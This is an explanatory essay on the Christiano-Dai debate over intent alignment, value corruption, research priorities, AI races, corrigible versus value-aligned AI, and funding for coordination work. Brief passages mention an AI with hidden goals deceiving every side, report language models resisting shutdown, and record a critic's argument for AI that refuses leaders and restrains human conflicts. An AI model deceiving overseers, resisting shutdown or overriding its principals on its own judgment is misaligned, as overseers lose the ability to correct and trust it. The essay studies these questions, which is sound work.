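Christiano has never claimed that intent alignment would be enough. On the AXRP podcast he said that failing at alignment as badly as possible would cause the future to lose close to 100 per cent of its value, but that AI could also go poorly in other ways. In 2021 he called intent alignment one step towards the broader goal of decoupling reflection from competition.

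Dai still objected to Christiano's narrow definition of alignment. When Christiano published it in 2018, he said that broader definitions included many problems he thought much less urgent. Those problems included helping people understand their values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI, both of which Dai considered crucial. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and said it wasn't obvious that alignment mattered more. He wanted to keep the problems separate because they probably need different techniques.

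The two then compared rough numbers. Christiano saw a more than one-in-three chance of clearly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective years" (roughly, years measured by how much thinking gets done). He guessed that in that case alignment failures would destroy about 20 per cent of the future's value. A third of 20 per cent, spread over 20 years, is about 0.3 per cent a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

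Dai thought that if superhuman AI came that soon, well-meaning AI that corrupts human values would be about as great a risk as AI with bad motives, and he put each risk above 20 per cent. He counted about 20 full-time researchers working on AI's motives and, as far as he knew, none working on the corruption of values. He argued that even if the second risk were a tenth as large, it should have two researchers. Christiano accepted ten to one as about the right ratio. Both therefore thought that more people should work on the corruption of values, though they disagreed about whether it should be two or twenty.

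By 2021, Christiano thought the value that people might lose through bad reflection was comparable in importance to alignment. He guessed that this problem received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment as alignment, and he saw a strong initial case for giving it more, though he would still give it less priority than Dai would.

Neglect matters because the first people to study a problem usually find the easiest improvements. If each doubling of the number of researchers solves the same share of a problem, an extra person achieves ten times as much on a problem with 10 researchers as on an equally important one with 100. Research on reflection could then be ten times harder and still be as good a use of that person's time.

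Christiano suspected that the main obstacle to protecting people's values was indifference, because most people don't think carefully about how their own values change. Dai saw this as an opportunity, because he thought it would be easier to convince a small number of AI designers to protect their users' values than to convince all the users to demand it.

### What the estimates of loss rest on

Dai guesses that more than half of the future's potential value will be lost to bad reflection, and Christiano guesses about 20 per cent. Both estimates are judgments rather than calculations from data.

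Dai doubts that people reason well without competitive pressure, and he also thinks that aligned AI could make their reasoning worse. It could give people power faster than their moral thinking develops, or invent entertainment more addictive than today's games and social media. While trying to help, it could also produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 proposal asked what would make people want to think hard if AI did all the competing. People now argue partly to look clever or loyal, which helps them win jobs and allies.

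About half of Christiano's estimate comes mainly from the danger that people will lock in a bad view, so that half depends on how soon they can do so and how tempting it is. Dai replied that such low figures imply that almost everyone eventually abandons their bad ideas, and asked what evidence there was for this. Someone in the earlier discussion had partly answered this by suggesting that schooling, new kinds of work and the decline of religion may already have changed people's values more than AI will, without anyone planning it. There is no obvious reason to welcome those changes and fear the ones that AI brings.

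In 2018 Christiano also set out what one argument for a large loss would have to establish:

- people's values are very sensitive to their surroundings;
- they could change enough within about a generation to destroy much of the future's value;
- AI speeds up such change much more than it speeds up understanding of how to prevent it, which he thought perhaps 50 per cent likely;
- better understanding would make a real difference;
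- researchers could gain that understanding in time.

If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true would be only 17 per cent. But values could go wrong in other ways, so a weak step in this argument doesn't show that the total risk is small.

Dai and Christiano may also measure loss differently. Dai takes seriously the possibility that some values are correct whatever people think. If so, a society that settled on the wrong ones could waste nearly everything, even if it was perfectly satisfied. Another view is that values are only what people come to want, in which case a society whose values drift still gets something it wants. Christiano didn't accept that the second view makes the problem easier, because people can also be wrong about how they would like their values to change.

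### The case for alignment first

An AI with hidden goals would be a dangerous adviser or treaty inspector, since it could deceive every side at once. An overseer also could not safely leave the competition to such an AI while taking time to reflect. Nearly every remedy that uses AI therefore depends on some success at alignment.

Some of the other work can also wait. Christiano pointed out that people don't need to know how to reflect well until they start reflecting, though he thought that helping them avoid errors might be more urgent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values, and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. He was less hopeful about defending people against manipulation, because an AI would need great skill to do that and would have to acquire it quickly.

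Dai questioned whether an AI could recognise an irreversible action without already knowing its overseer's values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might want to stop people from ever settling space, and would then count resources spent on anything else as a permanent loss. If the overseer might come to hold this view, the AI can't find an action that is reversible on every view the overseer might reach. It could still avoid actions that would be permanent on most of those views, such as starting a war.

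In a simple model, the order of priorities depends on the chance that alignment succeeds (a) and the share of the future's value that survives people's mistakes in reflection (r). If failed alignment loses everything, the expected share of value that survives is a × r.

| a | r | Value kept | Gain from raising a by 0.1 | Gain from raising r by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
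| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The first row is close to Christiano's guesses of a 20 per cent loss from each problem, and the second uses a loss from bad reflection closer to Dai's. The third describes someone who expects alignment to fail, so better reflection is worth little to them. But the calculation treats the two problems as separate. An agreement to slow down could raise both numbers, because it would also give alignment researchers more time.

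### The case for working on both

Success at alignment could shorten the time available for other work. Dai divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and officials understand, and illegible ones, which they don't. If a company delays a powerful AI only until it has solved the problems its leaders understand, solving those problems brings the release forward. Dai therefore tries to make illegible problems legible, mainly so that leaders will know they have a reason to wait.

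One critic replied that a problem probably isn't dangerous if nobody has described a convincing catastrophe after years of trying, and asked for an example of a problem that had once seemed obscure but later gained a clear account of the danger. Resistance to shutdown may be one. It was largely theoretical when Soares and colleagues wrote about it in 2015, and experimenters have since seen language models resist shutdown.

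Another critic thought that explaining things to leaders was useless, because companies ignore whatever is unprofitable to understand, and wanted to spread control of AI among many more people. Dai answered that those people would still compete in markets, so spreading power would not remove the pressure. The critic expected this competition to be mild enough to leave people some room to do the right thing. The race models give Dai some support, since extra competitors usually increased haste in them, but they assume that the winner gains a great deal. If no one could gain a decisive advantage, extra competitors would matter less.

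Starting early can also bring AI's help sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that people can bring useful applications forward by months, and sometimes years. They suggest collecting examples of bad decisions to train AI advisers, creating tests for negotiation tools, and persuading AI companies to set aside computing power for such projects. They also want institutions to be ready to adopt the tools as soon as they work. If AI capability doubles every four months, a tool delayed by six months has to handle AI that is 2.8 times as capable. Unlike a pause, this work doesn't usually require rivals to agree.

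Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination could help a small clique hold on to power, and that commitment tools could lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them. A commenter told Dai that the skills an AI would need for philosophy, such as reasoning precisely and noticing its own confusion, would also make it more capable in general. Dai agreed, and added that it is much easier to make an AI look good at philosophy than to make it actually good, which could give people false confidence. He would rather pause AI first, and treats better AI philosophers as part of the backup plan.

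### Would corrigible AI persuade leaders to agree?

The online essay *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* argues that as a corrigible AI learns what its overseer wants, it needs fewer instructions, until it is hard to distinguish from an AI that shares the overseer's values. According to the essay, if a race forced such AIs to act too fast for people to supervise, the AIs would prioritize a worldwide agreement to slow down. The essay acknowledges that others might distrust an AI that serves one overseer, but predicts that the AI would overcome this by being persuasive and by showing how dangerous an arms race is.

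A critic in the discussion called this distrust the fatal flaw. The critic argued that corrigible AI is no wiser or more moral than its overseer. In the critic's account, rival leaders don't want humanity to die out, but they don't want to lose a game of Chicken either, so giving each a brilliant and obedient assistant leads to a winner-take-all contest. The critic also claimed that 2 to 4 per cent of overseers are sociopaths, with perhaps a higher share among technology magnates and dictators. At those rates, a group of ten would have an 18 to 34 per cent chance of including at least one.

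A defender replied that the proposal was never meant for many overseers, and that it turns a technical problem into the difficult but ordinary problem of finding a trustworthy person. When asked which head of state or AI company chief would qualify, the defender named Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic.

The hopeful side has a better argument than the one in the thread. Alice's AI doesn't have to win Bob's trust if Bob's own AI independently tells him the same thing. Each leader would then hear about the danger from an adviser they have reason to believe. In a stag hunt, that could be enough to get both to hold back if each could also check that the other was doing so, but it wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma.

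Leaders can also refuse to be persuaded. As the critic points out, an overseer can tell a corrigible AI not to use its persuasive powers on him. A leader determined to race could give that order and so block advice that might have stopped him.

Another commenter distinguished doing what an overseer *means* from doing what the overseer *wants*. In this view, a corrigible AI warns that the overseer will regret an order but carries it out if the overseer insists. The essay's author expected the two approaches to converge for most people once they had superhuman help. The commenter replied that an AI loses its default safety to the extent that it acts on what people want instead of what they mean, because its designers then face all the difficulties of giving it the right values.

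### Giving AI values of its own

The critic in the thread wants AI to learn human values in general. Such an AI would put great weight on preventing humans from going extinct and would, in the critic's words, "keep a lid on their foolish conflicts over resources and status". It could refuse any leader's order to help with a reckless race.

*Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* describes value alignment as better in principle, but predicts that leaders of AI projects will choose obedient AI because it looks easier, safer and more appealing in the short term. People who want power have an especially strong reason not to build an AI that might refuse them.

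Whether AI with its own values would reduce racing depends on how far rivals share those values. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, leaders take more care when enmity is weaker. If both sides expected either project to produce an AI that treated them fairly, they would have much less reason to care who won. But if each side planned to install its own values, enmity could increase. The loser would then face an AI with fixed, hostile values, without the hope that a corrigible AI's overseer might relent or be succeeded by someone milder.

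Rivals would first have to agree on which values to share, then check that the finished AI held them. They would also be choosing values before they had finished reflecting. An AI that kept learning from people would reduce that problem, but someone would still have to decide which people it learned from and what it should do when they disagreed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, deliberately takes a middle course. It asks Claude to have good values, but for now to give higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but may not use deceit or sabotage to escape correction. It should also refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. As the critic in the thread notes, Amodei sees dangers on both sides, and counts misuse and the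 concentration of power among the dangers of pure obedience. The critic adds that Amodei does not discuss war between leaders equipped with AI.

This compromise could make a coup harder, but it would probably do less to prevent a race between lawful governments. An elected president who orders a crash programme to stay ahead of a rival isn't seizing power illegitimately, and two such presidents could race with AI systems that follow very similar constitutions. If the AI refused, they could turn to a supplier whose models would comply. Harms wants deference to be an AI's only goal and rejects mixed designs. According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, he would leave out even harmlessness.

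If AI remains correctable, the wisdom of the people who correct it matters a great deal. One commenter, replying to Dai, feared that public pressure could turn right answers into wrong ones, and proposed a worldwide search for philosophical talent. The winners would study in isolation from the public. To keep them honest, organisers could create 20 separate groups, later choose one at random, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. Another commenter predicted corruption, doubted that the plan would be popular, and observed that it mostly moves the alignment problem from the AI to the institution in charge of it. The plan also depends on coordination, because it assumes that nobody will force a decision for 30 years.

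### Work under way

Several organisations began or expanded work on these questions in 2025 and 2026, though on a small scale. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want about 30 per cent of people who work on existential risk to focus now on speeding up helpful AI applications, and think the share could reasonably exceed half later. These applications include automated alignment research and protection against pandemics as well as negotiation and judgment. The Future of Life Foundation supported Cotton-Barratt's work on their paper.

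The foundation is also supporting several projects that began in a 2025 fellowship programme, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. Forethought published more than 20 research papers in its first year. One series argues that people should aim for a nearly ideal future and not settle for survival. In its *2025 Fundraiser*, Forethought asked for $3.9 million to expand its work, including research on AI-enabled coups and the governance of space. It reported that it had enough for its basic budget until mid-December 2026.

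The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technology, covers coordination more directly. Its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) invited proposals on game theory for groups of people and AI systems, preventing collusion and deception, and cryptography for trustworthy coordination. Its call for proposals on *Coordination and accountability* argues that putting all alignment and oversight in one institution or model would create its own risks, and seeks ways for different parties to cooperate without a central authority.

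*Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant*, a notice of the 2025 programme, puts the total at $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for four areas, with grants from $10,000 to more than $300,000. If the areas received equal shares, work on interactions among many AI systems would get $1.1 million to $1.4 million a year. By comparison, the hundred or more employees whom Anthropic was moving to safety and related work would cost at least $20 million a year at $200,000 each, and that figure per employee is probably too low. These are only a few of the relevant budgets, but the gap is consistent with Christiano's guess about how little the field spends on reflection.

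Besides money, a lack of trust may limit the use of such tools. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased. The reply accepted that lack of trust could still hold some applications back, and proposed tests of a model's "epistemic virtue". Both a government choosing an AI mediator and an alignment researcher checking whether a model is honest would need such tests.
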